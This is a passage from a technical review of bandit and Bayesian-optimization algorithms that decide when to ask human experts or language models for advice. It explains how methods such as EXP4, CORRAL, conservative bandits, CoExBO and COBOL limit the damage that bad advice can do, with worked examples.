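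To predict workload, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Each participant went through 12 conditions of five and a half minutes. Easy or hard questions came every one or two minutes while the participant did nothing else, added numbers or transcribed a video. For each question, the participant had to choose a label for a food, draw a box around it or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. After each question, they rated aspects of their workload such as effort and frustration. A linear model then predicted workload from the initial workload and the recent questions and distractions.

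The average workload score was 0.40 for the group with limitations (including the therapists) and 0.36 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, which was almost 0.3. It mattered a lot in simulations with 16 foods:

| | Average chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0.29 |
| Always ask | 0.73 |
| Ask by the rule, workload model from people without limitations | 0.67 |
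| Ask by the rule, workload model from the group with limitations | 0.34 |

With the first workload model, the robot asked in 87% of cases and did almost as well as if it had always asked. With the second, it asked less often and did little better than if it had never asked. Whether asking less is worth the drop in performance depends on how much people mind being interrupted during a meal compared with the robot failing to pick up their food. Users may weigh these differently from the robot's designers.

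Banerjee and colleagues then tested a real robot with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis and severe mobility limitations. The foods were banana slices, baby carrots and cantaloupe. With the rule, the robot's task success was 26% higher than with the learner that never asks, and workload rose 47% less than when the robot always asked. These results support asking selectively, but only one participant came from the group that needs the robot, which is too few to show how well the workload model fits that group.

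The method has no guarantee against bad advice, because it assumes that the person always names the best action and the robot carries out the answer without testing it. That assumption is more plausible for someone watching a fork approach a banana than for a doctor choosing a drug. If the person kept naming a third, poor action for some food, the robot would get no new data on the favourite or the second-ranked action. G would stay the same, and the robot would keep asking and failing until the person's predicted workload became high enough to stop the questions.

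### Asking when the learner's choice is close to random

Some learners have no confidence intervals. They choose at random, and give higher probabilities to the actions that look better. Such a learner can decide when to ask by measuring the entropy of its probabilities,

−(sum of p × log p over all actions)

and asking when it exceeds a threshold. For three equally likely treatments the entropy is 1.10, the highest possible value. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 0.39. With a threshold of 0.7, the learner asks in the first case and acts alone in the second.

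Entropy measures how undecided the learner is, not how little data it has. If two treatments are equally good, the learner may give each a probability near one half even after thousands of patients, and keep asking the human which to choose when the choice makes no difference. HR-Bandit would stop asking, because its intervals shrink with more data even when the treatments are equally good. Entropy can also lead the learner to stop asking too soon, since a few lucky results may make it confident.

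This learner can use the expert's answer in two simple ways. It can play the recommended action and record the real result, or play its own action and subtract a penalty from the recorded reward if the expert disagreed. If the expert is good, the penalty steers the learner away from bad actions faster than the results alone would.

With a bad expert, the penalty can leave the learner permanently on the worse treatment. Suppose A works for 70% of patients and B for 50%, the doctor always recommends B, and the penalty is 0.3. If the learner asks each time it plays A, A's recorded average tends to 0.4, which is below B's 0.5. The learner settles on B, its entropy falls and it stops asking. The past penalties stay in A's average, so the learner keeps losing 0.2 per patient. A penalty below 0.2, the true difference between the treatments, could not reverse their order in the long run, but nobody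 knows that difference beforehand.

Playing a bad recommendation also leaves that patient with a worse treatment, but the record stays correct, which the proof of HR-Bandit's robustness requires. A learner that always followed the doctor's recommendations would still need something like the width test, because a doctor who always recommended B could keep it from trying A.

### What the learner gives up by not asking

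In Su and colleagues' formula, Δ grows with the cube root of c, the cost of a question, which they note can include the expert's time as well as the expert's mistakes. The limit on the number of questions falls with the square of Δ. If c becomes eight times as large, Δ should double. The learner may then ask about a quarter as many questions, and it may lose up to twice as much on each patient it treats alone.

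A learner that asks the doctor less often also learns less about the doctor. HR-Bandit and MixUCB ask only when the learner is uncertain, which is when it is least able to tell whether the answer is right. They never ask about a patient for whom the learner has already identified the best treatment. Such a question would test the doctor without putting the patient's treatment at risk, because the learner could compare the doctor's answer with its own and still give the right treatment.

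If the learner asks 20 extra questions of this kind, with two treatments each, a doctor who is right 95% of the time (the skilled doctor from the first section) has a 98% chance of getting at least 17 right. A doctor who guesses has about a 0.1% chance. The test would therefore separate the two quite reliably without harming anyone, and the learner could then choose Δ and ζ to suit the doctor. It would not protect against an adversary, who could answer these questions correctly and lie about the others. It could also mislead the learner about an honest doctor, because the patients the learner already understands are often the common ones, and it needs help with the rare ones.

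## What other ways are there to use advice that may be bad?

HR-Bandit tests each proposal against the data on that option and does not track the adviser's past performance. Other algorithms score the adviser, or choose whether to follow the adviser or the learner rather than judging each proposal separately. Some treat the human's normal practice as a minimum level of performance, some take advice only once, and others ignore an adviser after a bad recommendation.

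### Weighting advisers by their results

EXP4 treats the human as one adviser among several and gives more weight to advisers whose recommendations pay off. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and for each patient the algorithm does the following:

1. It collects a recommendation from every adviser.
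2. It gives each of the K treatments a probability of (1 − ε) times that treatment's share of the total weight, plus ε/K.
3. It draws a treatment, observes the reward and divides it by the treatment's probability.
4. It multiplies the weight of every adviser who recommended that treatment by exp(ε × scaled reward / K).

Suppose there are two treatments, ε is 0.1, and the advisers are a doctor, a rule that always recommends A and a rule that always recommends B. Each adviser has a weight of 1, and the doctor recommends A. Advisers with two thirds of the total weight recommend A, so the algorithm plays A with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.05 = 0.65. If the algorithm plays A and A works, the scaled reward is 1/0.65 = 1.54, and the weights of the doctor and of "always A" both rise to exp(0.1 × 1.54 / 2) = 1.08. If the algorithm plays B and B works, the scaled reward is 1/0.35 = 2.86, and the weight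 of "always B" rises to 1.15. If the treatment fails, the weights stay the same.

B's success counts for more because the algorithm chooses B less often. On average, an adviser's credit per patient equals the success rate of the treatments it recommended, even if the algorithm rarely follows that adviser.

With N advisers and a well-chosen ε, the expected reward over T patients is at most 2.62√(TK ln N) below that of the best adviser. For the three advisers above and 10,000 patients, this is 389. So EXP4 earns on average at most 389 less than it would by always giving the better treatment, even if the doctor is hostile, and at most 389 less than it would by obeying the doctor, even if the doctor is excellent. The theorem holds however the advisers come up with their advice, and even if the treatments' success rates change. But the guarantee is only relative to the best adviser. Without the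 two fixed rules, and with only bad doctors as advisers, EXP4 would end up following the least bad doctor.

Unlike HR-Bandit, EXP4 can also learn which patients the doctor is good with. Suppose a clinic sorts its patients into ten equally large groups and runs a separate copy of the three-adviser algorithm in each. The total bound rises from 389 to about 1,230, but it now compares the algorithm with the best choice in each group, such as following the doctor for younger patients and always giving B to older ones.

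*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) establishes that the best possible regret for such an algorithm over T rounds is of order √(TK log(N/K)) when there are more advisers (N) than actions (K), and √(TN) when there are fewer. The proof divides the advisers into about K/2 groups, each of which recommends only its own two actions. One adviser in one group is right slightly more often than chance. Playing one group's actions gives no information about the other groups, so the learner has to test the groups one at a time. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound that also depends on how much the advisers agree.

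One of the advisers could be a learning algorithm such as RLinUCB. The theorem would still hold, but it compares EXP4 with the recommendations the learner actually made, which could be much worse than the ones it would have made with more data.

### Choosing between the doctor and the learner

A master algorithm decides for each patient whether the doctor or the learner chooses the treatment. But the learner improves only if it is given patients. Suppose it has regret 2√n after n patients of its own, and the doctor loses 0.02 per patient. The learner's average loss falls to the doctor's level after 10,000 patients. If the master at first gives the learner only one patient in 20, reaching that level takes 200,000 patients in total.

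*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) proves that this problem has no general solution. There are two algorithms for which every master algorithm that combines them has linear regret, even though one of the two has constant regret when it runs alone.

The learner would perform better if it also learned from the doctor's patients, as it does in HR-Bandit. But if the doctor always prescribes the same drug, it learns nothing about the other drugs from those patients. In many designs, including *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020), an algorithm that receives no feedback in a round doesn't update.

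CORRAL, the master algorithm from Agarwal and colleagues, needs an extra condition on the learner. It picks the doctor or the learner at random and divides the loss by the probability of that pick. A learner that treats one patient in 20 therefore receives losses 20 times their real size, and zeros for the other patients. The extra condition is that the learner's regret grows at most in proportion to this inflation. Optimistic learners such as UCB generally don't meet it without modification.

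CORRAL also reduces an algorithm's probability slowly. Suppose the learner's total loss exceeds the doctor's by 10, in units set by the master's learning rate. Exponential weights, like those in EXP4, would then give the learner about one patient in 22,000, while CORRAL's formula would give it about one in 11. When an algorithm's probability is low, CORRAL updates it faster so that the algorithm can recover quickly if it improves.

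The regret depends on the learning rate, which someone has to set in advance. For a learner with d features and regret d√T, and a typical tolerance for inflated losses, one setting gives regret of order √T with a perfect doctor and d²√T with a bad one. With five features and 10,000 patients, ignoring constants, that is 100 with a perfect doctor and 2,500 with a bad one, compared with 500 for the learner alone. A more cautious setting gives about 500 with a perfect doctor and 1,000 with a bad one.

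Regret balancing is simpler and works with unmodified learners. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020) describes a master algorithm that always plays the base algorithm with the lowest estimated regret so far. A base algorithm can have low regret because it chooses well or because it has had few turns, so this rule balances exploiting and exploring. The master must be given a bound on the best base algorithm's regret.

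Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, let each algorithm come with its own limit, which may be false. The master plays the one whose limit is lowest for the number of turns it has had. Suppose the doctor's limit is 0.02 per patient and the learner's is 2√n (or n, if that is smaller). If both limits are true, the patients divide like this:

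| Patients so far | Treated by the doctor | Treated by the learner | Limit on total loss | Limit for the learner alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 6,180 | 3,820 | 247 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 95,125 | 904,875 | 3,805 | 2,000 |

The clinic gets a warm start, and in the long run it loses at most about twice as much as the learner would alone.

The master detects false limits by comparing average rewards. It adds the promised maximum loss per patient and a margin for chance to the doctor's average, and subtracts a margin for chance from the learner's average. If the doctor's total is still lower, the master removes the doctor. Suppose the best treatment works for 70% of patients and the doctor's choices work for 50%. If the margins are √(3.8/n), like the widths in earlier examples, and the averages equal their expected values, the master removes the doctor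 after about 2,760 of the doctor's patients. By then, the expected number of successes among those patients is about 550 lower than it would have been with the best treatment.

In Pacchiano and colleagues' general bound, a false limit of η per patient adds a loss of order d²/η for a learner with regret d√n, plus a term that grows slowly with T. A stricter limit therefore adds a larger loss if it is false. With η = 0, the master would assign the learner almost no patients and might never detect that the doctor was bad. With η = 1/√T, the regret is of order √T if the limit is true and d²√T if it is false, the same as with CORRAL's bolder setting.

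The comparison is fair only if the doctor and the learner treat similar patients on average. It also uses overall averages, so if a doctor is excellent with older patients and poor with younger ones, the method may stop relying on the doctor for both groups.

*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) extends this design to agents that make a sequence of decisions in each turn. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) extends it with a Bayesian approach to choosing the algorithm with the least regret.

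### Exploring only from savings

A clinic may worry less about its doctors than about a new algorithm that experiments on patients. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to try new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They treat its existing practice as a default action with mean reward μ₀ and require, for every t,

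sum of the mean rewards of the first t actions ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where α is the fraction the learner may lose, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each round of the default action adds αμ₀ to it, which the learner can spend on exploration.

The Conservative UCB algorithm finds the optimistic choice and uses the lower confidence bounds of the new actions to calculate what the budget would be after playing it. If the result is at least zero, the algorithm plays the optimistic choice. Otherwise, it plays the default.

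Suppose the usual treatment works for 50% of patients and α is 0.1. Each patient on it adds 0.05 to the budget. The learner has no data on a new treatment, so it has to assume a success rate of 0, and trying it lowers the budget by 0.45. The learner therefore gives the usual treatment to nine patients before trying the new one on the tenth.

If the new treatment works for 60%, the lower bound rises as the learner tries it, and each further trial requires fewer patients on the usual treatment. With a width of √(3.8/n) and an average equal to the true mean, the learner can give everyone the new treatment after about 130 patients on the usual one and 40 on the new one. The usual treatment's success rate is 0.1 lower, so giving it to those 130 patients means about 13 fewer expected successes. With α = 0.01, about 1,800 patients would have to receive the usual treatment first, which means about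 180 fewer expected successes.

Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new actions. Wu and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible. The obvious alternative is to play the default until the budget covers any loss the learner could later incur. This multiplies the √(KT) term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example, instead of adding a separate term.

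In the simulations, the default action had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Lattimore's algorithm, which allows lower regret against a favoured action, had low regret over the whole run but fell below the floor in early rounds.

The floor protects patients from the learner's bad choices, but not from the doctor's. If the usual treatment works for only 20% of patients, the method guarantees a success rate of only 18%. The method also assumes that the default's mean reward stays the same. If the clinic measures a doctor's success rate and the doctor then starts making worse choices, the learner will keep adding to its budget as if nothing had changed.

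*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to a default that depends on the patient, such as a doctor's prescribing policy. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) changes the safety test and the choice of action to improve performance in practice. Safety is harder to ensure when an action affects later decisions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default may not rebuild the budget immediately, because earlier exploration may have led to a bad situation. For example, the usual treatment may work less well for a patient whose illness worsened during an experiment.

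### A hint given once

A doctor who has no time to comment on individual patients could still give advice before the first one arrives. *Leveraging Initial Hints for Free in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that receives one guess at the best action. Each action is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. HR-Bandit's lifestyle changes are similar in that, for a given treatment, the best change is the same for every patient.

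The learner estimates η, the hint's loss per round, by comparing the hint with a slightly altered version. If it knew η, it would only have to check whether the hint's total loss over T rounds, ηT, is below the usual regret of order d√T.

These trials lose little reward because the reward is almost flat near the best action. Suppose the weights have length 1 and the hint is perfect, with a reward of 1. A sideways step of 0.1 from the hint lowers the reward only to 0.995. But if the hint is off by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the same step can change the reward by about 0.03. The reward lost by testing a good hint is proportional to the square of the step, while the change that can reveal a bad one is proportional to the step itself.

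The learner uses steps of about T to the power −1/4, or 0.1 for 10,000 rounds. It draws a random direction and then keeps testing that same direction, because drawing a new one each time would make the difference much harder to detect. It also tests the opposite of the hint, in case the hint is terrible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

min(ηT + √T, d√T)

With a perfect hint, the regret falls from d√T to √T, and with a bad one it is no higher than usual, apart from constants and logarithms. This is consistent with Lattimore's result that favouring one action increases the regret for others. A similar tradeoff applies here, because the regret compared with the hint times the worst-case regret must be at least of order dT. With d = 25 and T = 10,000, the regret compared with the hint can be 100 and the worst-case regret 2,500. In an ordinary bandit with 25 separate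 actions, lowering the regret for one action to 100 raises the worst case from 500 to 2,500. In the linear problem the worst case is already 2,500 without a hint, so using the hint doesn't raise it.

Cutkosky and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a hint can't help unless it loses less than d/√T per round, ignoring constants. For d = 25, this threshold is 0.25 over 10,000 rounds and 0.025 over a million. The method also requires the choice of action to have a large enough effect on the reward.

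Because the hint can't depend on what happens later, an adversary has little power in this design, but the doctor also can't help with an unusual patient.

The learner can also treat early advice as imaginary data. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and B for 50%, but the doctor says that B works for 70%. If the learner records this advice as n₀ imaginary patients, B's average falls to 60% only after n₀ real patients have received it. *ParetoBandit* (2026) studies the choice of n₀ for a bandit that decides which language model should answer each request. Its prior is equivalent to about 1,164 observations. With a prior that strong, the learner would lose about 116 expected successes before B's average fell to A's true rate. With a prior equivalent to ten observations, it would lose only one, but the prior would also help much less when the advice was correct.

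### Ignoring advisers after bad recommendations

When there are many advisers, a learner can stop listening to some of them. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) considers n honest learners who face the same K actions, and m malicious participants. An honest learner explores only a small set of actions and occasionally asks a random participant for a recommendation. It then adds the recommended action to its set and drops a less-played one.

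If everyone is honest, the best action spreads through the group and no learner has to try all K actions. But a single malicious participant who recommends random actions eventually makes every learner try all K, and regret grows as fast as if each had worked alone.

In Vial and colleagues' method, the learner temporarily blocks an adviser whose recommendation fails. The learner divides time into phases that get longer. If the recommended action isn't the one it plays most in the next phase, it blocks the adviser until the phase whose number is the square of the current one (or another power above 1). An adviser who fails in phase 10 is blocked until phase 100, and one who fails again then is blocked until phase 10,000. Early blocks are short because honest advisers, who are also learning, make mistakes when they have little data. Later blocks are long, so a malicious adviser rarely gets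 a chance to do harm.

Regret per learner is of order (m + K/n) log T / g, where g is the reward gap, compared with K log T / g for a learner alone. With K = 100 actions, n = 25 honest learners and m = 10 malicious participants, m + K/n is 14, compared with 100 for K. The constants reduce this advantage. If all the gaps are equal and the blocks use squares, the theorem's main term is 41% of the main term for a learner alone. In a simulation with the same numbers of actions and participants, blocking cut regret by more than half compared with the same method without blocking.

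The guarantee holds for any malicious strategy, including giving good advice at first to build trust. But it requires at least one honest learner to have the best action in its permanent set from the beginning.

The rule is too harsh for a clinic with one doctor. If one mistake in phase 10 blocks the doctor until phase 100, nobody else can give advice in the meantime. The rule also blocks an adviser for recommending the second-best action, and it would stop a doctor who is wrong about older patients from advising on younger ones.

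### Language models as advisers

Language models can advise on every decision, but their errors may be systematic. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), language models played bandits whose actions had meaningful names. Names that fitted the rewards improved performance, but misleading names made it much worse because the models explored less. The models also explored more when rewards were negative numbers than when equivalent rewards were positive. The experiments had few repetitions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. An adviser misled by a drug's name could make the same mistake with every patient, so asking it more often would not help.

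*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a language model's predictions as imaginary data, like the prior described above. It gives the predictions less weight if earlier ones were inaccurate, and reduces their weight as real data arrive. The predictions helped when the model had relevant knowledge, but hurt when it could not interpret the features. Even when the model had relevant knowledge, a badly worded prompt led to more regret than the learner had alone.

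The accuracy check can also fail when prediction errors are small. For example, if all news articles have click rates between 2% and 4%, a model can be accurate to within two percentage points and still rank them in the wrong order.

EXP4 can also handle uncertain prompts by treating each one as an adviser. In the earlier example, replacing the doctor with ten prompts would raise the bound from 389 to about 585. *LIBRA* has none of these protections.

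In *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), Berdica, Acero and colleagues question whether a language model needs to take part in each decision. Their algorithm LLMP-UCB asks the model repeatedly and estimates uncertainty from its answers. The estimate can be misleading because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ordinary bandits that received the text as lists of numbers (embeddings) were at least as accurate, at a fraction of the cost. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes other roles for language models, such as turning text into contexts or a user's goals into rewards.

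### How the designs compare

The regret bounds below omit constant factors. They also omit logarithmic factors, except in the first and last rows. The bounds for CORRAL and regret balancing assume a learner with regret d√T.

| Design | What it must know | Whom it protects | Regret bound | Can it learn which patients the human is good with? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXP4 | The number of rounds | The clinic from bad advisers, if at least one is good | √(TK log N) more than the best adviser | Yes, with a separate copy for each group |
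| CORRAL | The number of rounds and the learner's regret bound | The clinic from a bad doctor or a bad learner | √T with a perfect doctor, d²√T with a bad one (bold setting) | Only with a separate master for each group |
| Regret balancing | A regret limit for each algorithm, at least one of them true | The clinic from a bad doctor or a bad learner | The lower limit if both are true; d√T + d²/η if the doctor's is false | Only with a separate master for each group |
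| Conservative bandits | The default's mean reward, or data to estimate it | Patients from the learner's experiments | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) | No |
| Initial hint | The number of rounds, and that rewards are linear | The learner from a bad hint | min(ηT + √T, d√T) | No |
| Blocking | Roughly how many participants are honest | Honest learners from malicious advisers | (m + K/n) log T / g | No |

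## How does this work when each trial is a costly experiment?

A laboratory looking for a better battery faces the same problem as the clinic, but with far fewer trials. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 variables to set, such as the proportions of the ingredients and the processing temperature. Each experiment can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, so the laboratory may have to stop after 30. It often employs people who have worked with similar materials for years. Their advice could save much of the budget, but the laboratory has little time to find out whether it is good.

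### A bandit with infinitely many actions

The standard method for choosing such experiments is Bayesian optimization, a bandit algorithm whose actions are designs. A design is a setting of all the variables at once. No learner can try every possible temperature, so the method assumes that similar designs give similar results. Its statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, gives each design x an estimated mean μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x):

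μ(x) = kᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists the results so far and λ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how closely the results of designs x and x′ should be related. K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of designs already tried, and k is the vector of kernel values between x and each of those designs.

Suppose a laboratory is looking for the best temperature for a reaction. It measures results in standard deviations above or below what it would expect of an untested temperature, and the noise is negligible. The kernel is exp(−r²/200), where r is the difference between two temperatures in degrees. The first trial, at 200 °C, gives a result of +1. The model's predictions are then:

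| Temperature | Mean | Uncertainty | Mean + 1 × uncertainty | Mean + 2 × uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 °C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 205 °C | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 210 °C | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| 220 °C | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 2.12 |
| 250 °C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The learner next tries the design with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x). That design is about 8 degrees from the first trial with β = 1 and about 13 degrees away with β = 2, because a higher β gives more weight to the uncertainty, σ(x).

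A laboratory also has a different aim from a clinic, where every patient who gets a worse treatment is a loss. A failed experiment uses up only money and time, so the laboratory's main concern is the best design it finds. That design's shortfall from the best possible one is called simple regret, and it can't exceed the average regret over all the trials. So if total regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of trials, the best design found approaches the best possible one as trials continue.

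For the upper-confidence rule, regret after T trials is of order γ_T√T, where γ_T is the most information that T trials could give about the unknown function. γ_T is the logarithm of a determinant, similar to the one that bounded the sum of the widths in HR-Bandit's robustness proof. It grows like log T for a linear model and like (log T)^(d+1) for the kernel in the example, where d is the number of variables.

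### Advice that fades on a schedule

*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024) describes an earlier study by Kanarik and colleagues of a semiconductor process. Experts sped up the search at first but may have slowed it later, possibly because they tended to change only one or two variables at a time. This suggests listening to the expert early and relying on the data afterwards.

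πBO does this with a formula. Before the first trial, the expert states how likely each design is to be the best one. If π(x) is that probability and α(x) is the learner's own score for the design, such as its upper confidence bound, the learner tries the design with the highest

α(x) × π(x)^(γ/t)

where t is the number of the trial and γ is a constant above 1. As t grows, the exponent tends to 0 and the second factor tends to 1 for every design. The exception is a design to which the expert gives a probability of exactly 0. That design stays excluded forever, because 0 to any positive power is 0.

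Few experts can state a probability for every design. CoExBO, which Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, introduced, instead shows the expert pairs of designs and asks which is better. It fits a second model to the answers and averages the two models' means. The expert's model gets the weight

w = σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_E² + γt²σ_D²)

where σ_D is the uncertainty of the model based on the data and σ_E that of the model based on the expert's answers. Without the term γt²σ_D², this would be the usual way to combine two estimates, with more weight on the more certain one. The extra term lowers the expert's weight as the trials go on.

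*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with γ = 0.1, in a method called HL-MBO. A neural network trained on related problems replaces the model based on the data alone. For each trial, the learner offers two designs, one from the combined model and one from the data alone, and explains how each variable contributed to their scores. The expert picks one.

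The table shows how quickly the advice loses influence. The πBO numbers are for γ = 10 and an expert who thinks one design is 100 times as likely as another to be the best. The HL-MBO numbers are for two models that are equally uncertain.

| Trial | πBO: factor in favour of the expert's design | HL-MBO: weight of the expert's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 48% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 22% |
| 10 | 100 | 8% |
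| 30 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.1% |

Neither column depends on whether the expert has been right. An expert whose first nine suggestions all worked has the same weight in trial 10 as one whose suggestions all failed, if their answers were equally consistent. A hostile expert who answers consistently may get more weight than an honest one who hesitates, because consistent answers make σ_E smaller.

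Adachi and colleagues' no-harm guarantee means that CoExBO converges to ordinary Bayesian optimization even if the expert is hostile. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues say they use "no-harm" for this asymptotic behaviour. They prove that the expert's weight w tends to 0 as t grows, but this doesn't limit the damage done before w becomes small. Suppose the expert's model is completely certain, so that σ_E = 0. The weight in trial t is then 1/(1 + 0.1t²). Over an endless run these weights add up to about 4.5, and the first ten trials account for 3.5 of that. HL-MBO's main test had a budget of ten trials, so about four fifths of such an expert's total influence would fall within it.

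That test was about laser-driven nuclear fusion, where a facility can fire about ten shots in a day and has only a few such days a year. The learner adjusted five laser pulse parameters to raise the energy yield. Human experts took part, but the shots were simulated. Two physicists compared 100 pairs of designs in about an hour, and two experts chose between the learner's suggestions during the search. HL-MBO reached the best design after 4 shots, compared with 9 for the other methods. (The paper reports a 44% improvement, but 4 shots are 56% fewer than 9.) CoExBO also improved when it used the same network but didn't catch up with HL-MBO, so part of HL-MBO's advantage came from the network's earlier training.

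In five further problems, such as finding superconductors and tuning machine-learning programs, a program with access to the true values simulated the expert. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues then made its advice worse in two ways. First, they drew the pairs for it to compare from the worst region of designs. HL-MBO did less well but still beat CoExBO, and in most problems it matched a learner with similar training and no expert. Second, they made the answers right only 75% or 50% of the time. At 75%, the answers still helped in most problems. An expert who is right 50% of the time is guessing rather than misleading the learner, and the researchers did not report a test with an expert who was usually wrong.

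Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with human experts on the design of lithium-ion batteries, and report a significant speedup over eight other methods.

### One design from each

In each round of *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023), the laboratory tests one design from the human and one from the machine, without weighing the expert's advice. The human and the machine both see the two results. The paper motivates this approach with evidence that people tend to stay close to what they know. The machine compensates by exploring more widely than usual, with an exploration parameter β about 2.6 (√7) times the normal value.

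The machine is protected against a bad human because it chooses half of the experiments itself and gets extra data from the other half. Gupta and colleagues count only the better design in each pair towards regret, and by that measure the regret bound has the same order as the machine's alone, whatever the human does. In a clinic, where every patient's outcome counts, the same policy would have linear regret with a hostile doctor, because the doctor would choose the treatment for half of the patients.

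Including the human raises the bound on average regret by a constant factor. The machine chooses the designs for only half of the experiments, which multiplies the bound by √2. The wider exploration multiplies it by a further (1 + √7)/2, or about 1.8. Together, these make the bound with a hostile human about 2.6 times the bound for the machine alone.

A second theorem gives a better bound if the human is an expert. It assumes that the human's model of the problem is better than the machine's, and that any errors in the human's model shrink as results come in. The bound is a kind of average of two bounds, one based on the machine's model and one on the human's. This supports the conclusion that the team can do better than the machine if the human's model is good, and better than a human who explores too little and might otherwise never find the best design. It doesn't support Gupta and colleagues'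 stronger conclusion that the team converges faster than either partner alone, because an average of two numbers can't be lower than both.

Adachi and colleagues object that alternating is wasteful when one partner is clearly better, since half of the experiments then go to the worse one.

Gupta and colleagues tested BO-Muse with four postdoctoral researchers and four postgraduate students. Participants chose two settings for each of two machine-learning programs by clicking on a plot, with 3 random starting points and 30 further rounds. Four worked with BO-Muse and four worked alone, and the BO-Muse group had lower error rates on both programs. With four people in each group, a difference in skill between the groups could explain some of the gap.

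They also worked with a leading expert on shields that protect spacecraft from debris. The expert found two designs that worked within the first four rounds, then spent four more failing to make them lighter. The machine's suggestions seemed to have no influence until the next four rounds, when the expert began to borrow from them. This led to another successful design and then to the best one of the search, which had a polymer outer layer in direct contact with a metal backing, unlike any established shield. This was a single run without a comparison, and Gupta and colleagues present it as a demonstration.

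### A veto that the learner can overrule

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, ask less of the expert. Their algorithm, COBOL, proposes a design and the expert only accepts or rejects it. COBOL learns from these answers which designs the expert is likely to reject. It assumes that the expert rejects design x with probability

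1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

where g is a smooth function that the learner doesn't know. If g(x) is 0, the expert is undecided, and if it is 3, the expert rejects the design 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues describe the task as making a quantity as small as possible. In terms of rewards, COBOL works like this:

1. It finds its own optimistic choice U.
2. It finds a second design E, which has a high upper confidence bound but also a good chance of the expert's approval. A weight λ sets how much the approval counts.
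3. It drops E and tries U, without asking the expert, unless UCB(E) is at least as high as the highest lower confidence bound of any design, and σ(U) ≤ η × σ(E).
4. If E passes, COBOL asks the expert about it, but only if it is still unsure what the expert would answer. After a rejection, it looks for new candidates without running an experiment. Otherwise, it tries E.

The conditions in step 3 are close to HR-Bandit's two tests, with η in place of ζ. The first condition is a little stricter because it compares E with every design, not only with U.

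The no-harm guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret over n experiments is of order

γ_n√n

which is the same order as without an expert. It holds for any expert, because the tests use only the results of experiments. The handover guarantee limits the number of questions in T rounds to the order of

(γ′_T)² × log(T × N / δ)

where γ′_T is the same measure of information as before, but for the expert's function g. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every possible g to within 1/T. For a linear kernel this limit grows like (log T)³, so the share of rounds with a question tends to zero. Unlike the no-harm guarantee, it assumes that the expert's answers follow a fixed function g. An adversary who changes tactics during the search would break that assumption.

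The no-harm bound multiplies the regret bound for ordinary Bayesian optimization by a factor that depends on η. Xu and colleagues give this factor as (2 + η)/4, which is 1.25 for their recommended η of 3. The argument used for HR-Bandit gives 1 + η, or 4. The first factor is probably smaller because Xu and colleagues compare with a looser bound. At η = 1 their formula gives 0.75, which would mean that the worst case improves even with a hostile expert, and that can't be right.

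During the search, the weight λ rises when the learner is confident that the expert would tend to reject E, and falls otherwise. Xu and colleagues describe this as the level of trust adjusting to the data, but λ doesn't depend on whether the expert's earlier answers led to good results. An expert who rejected every good design could therefore push λ up. This doesn't affect the guarantee because, as Xu and colleagues point out, their proof doesn't rely on λ.

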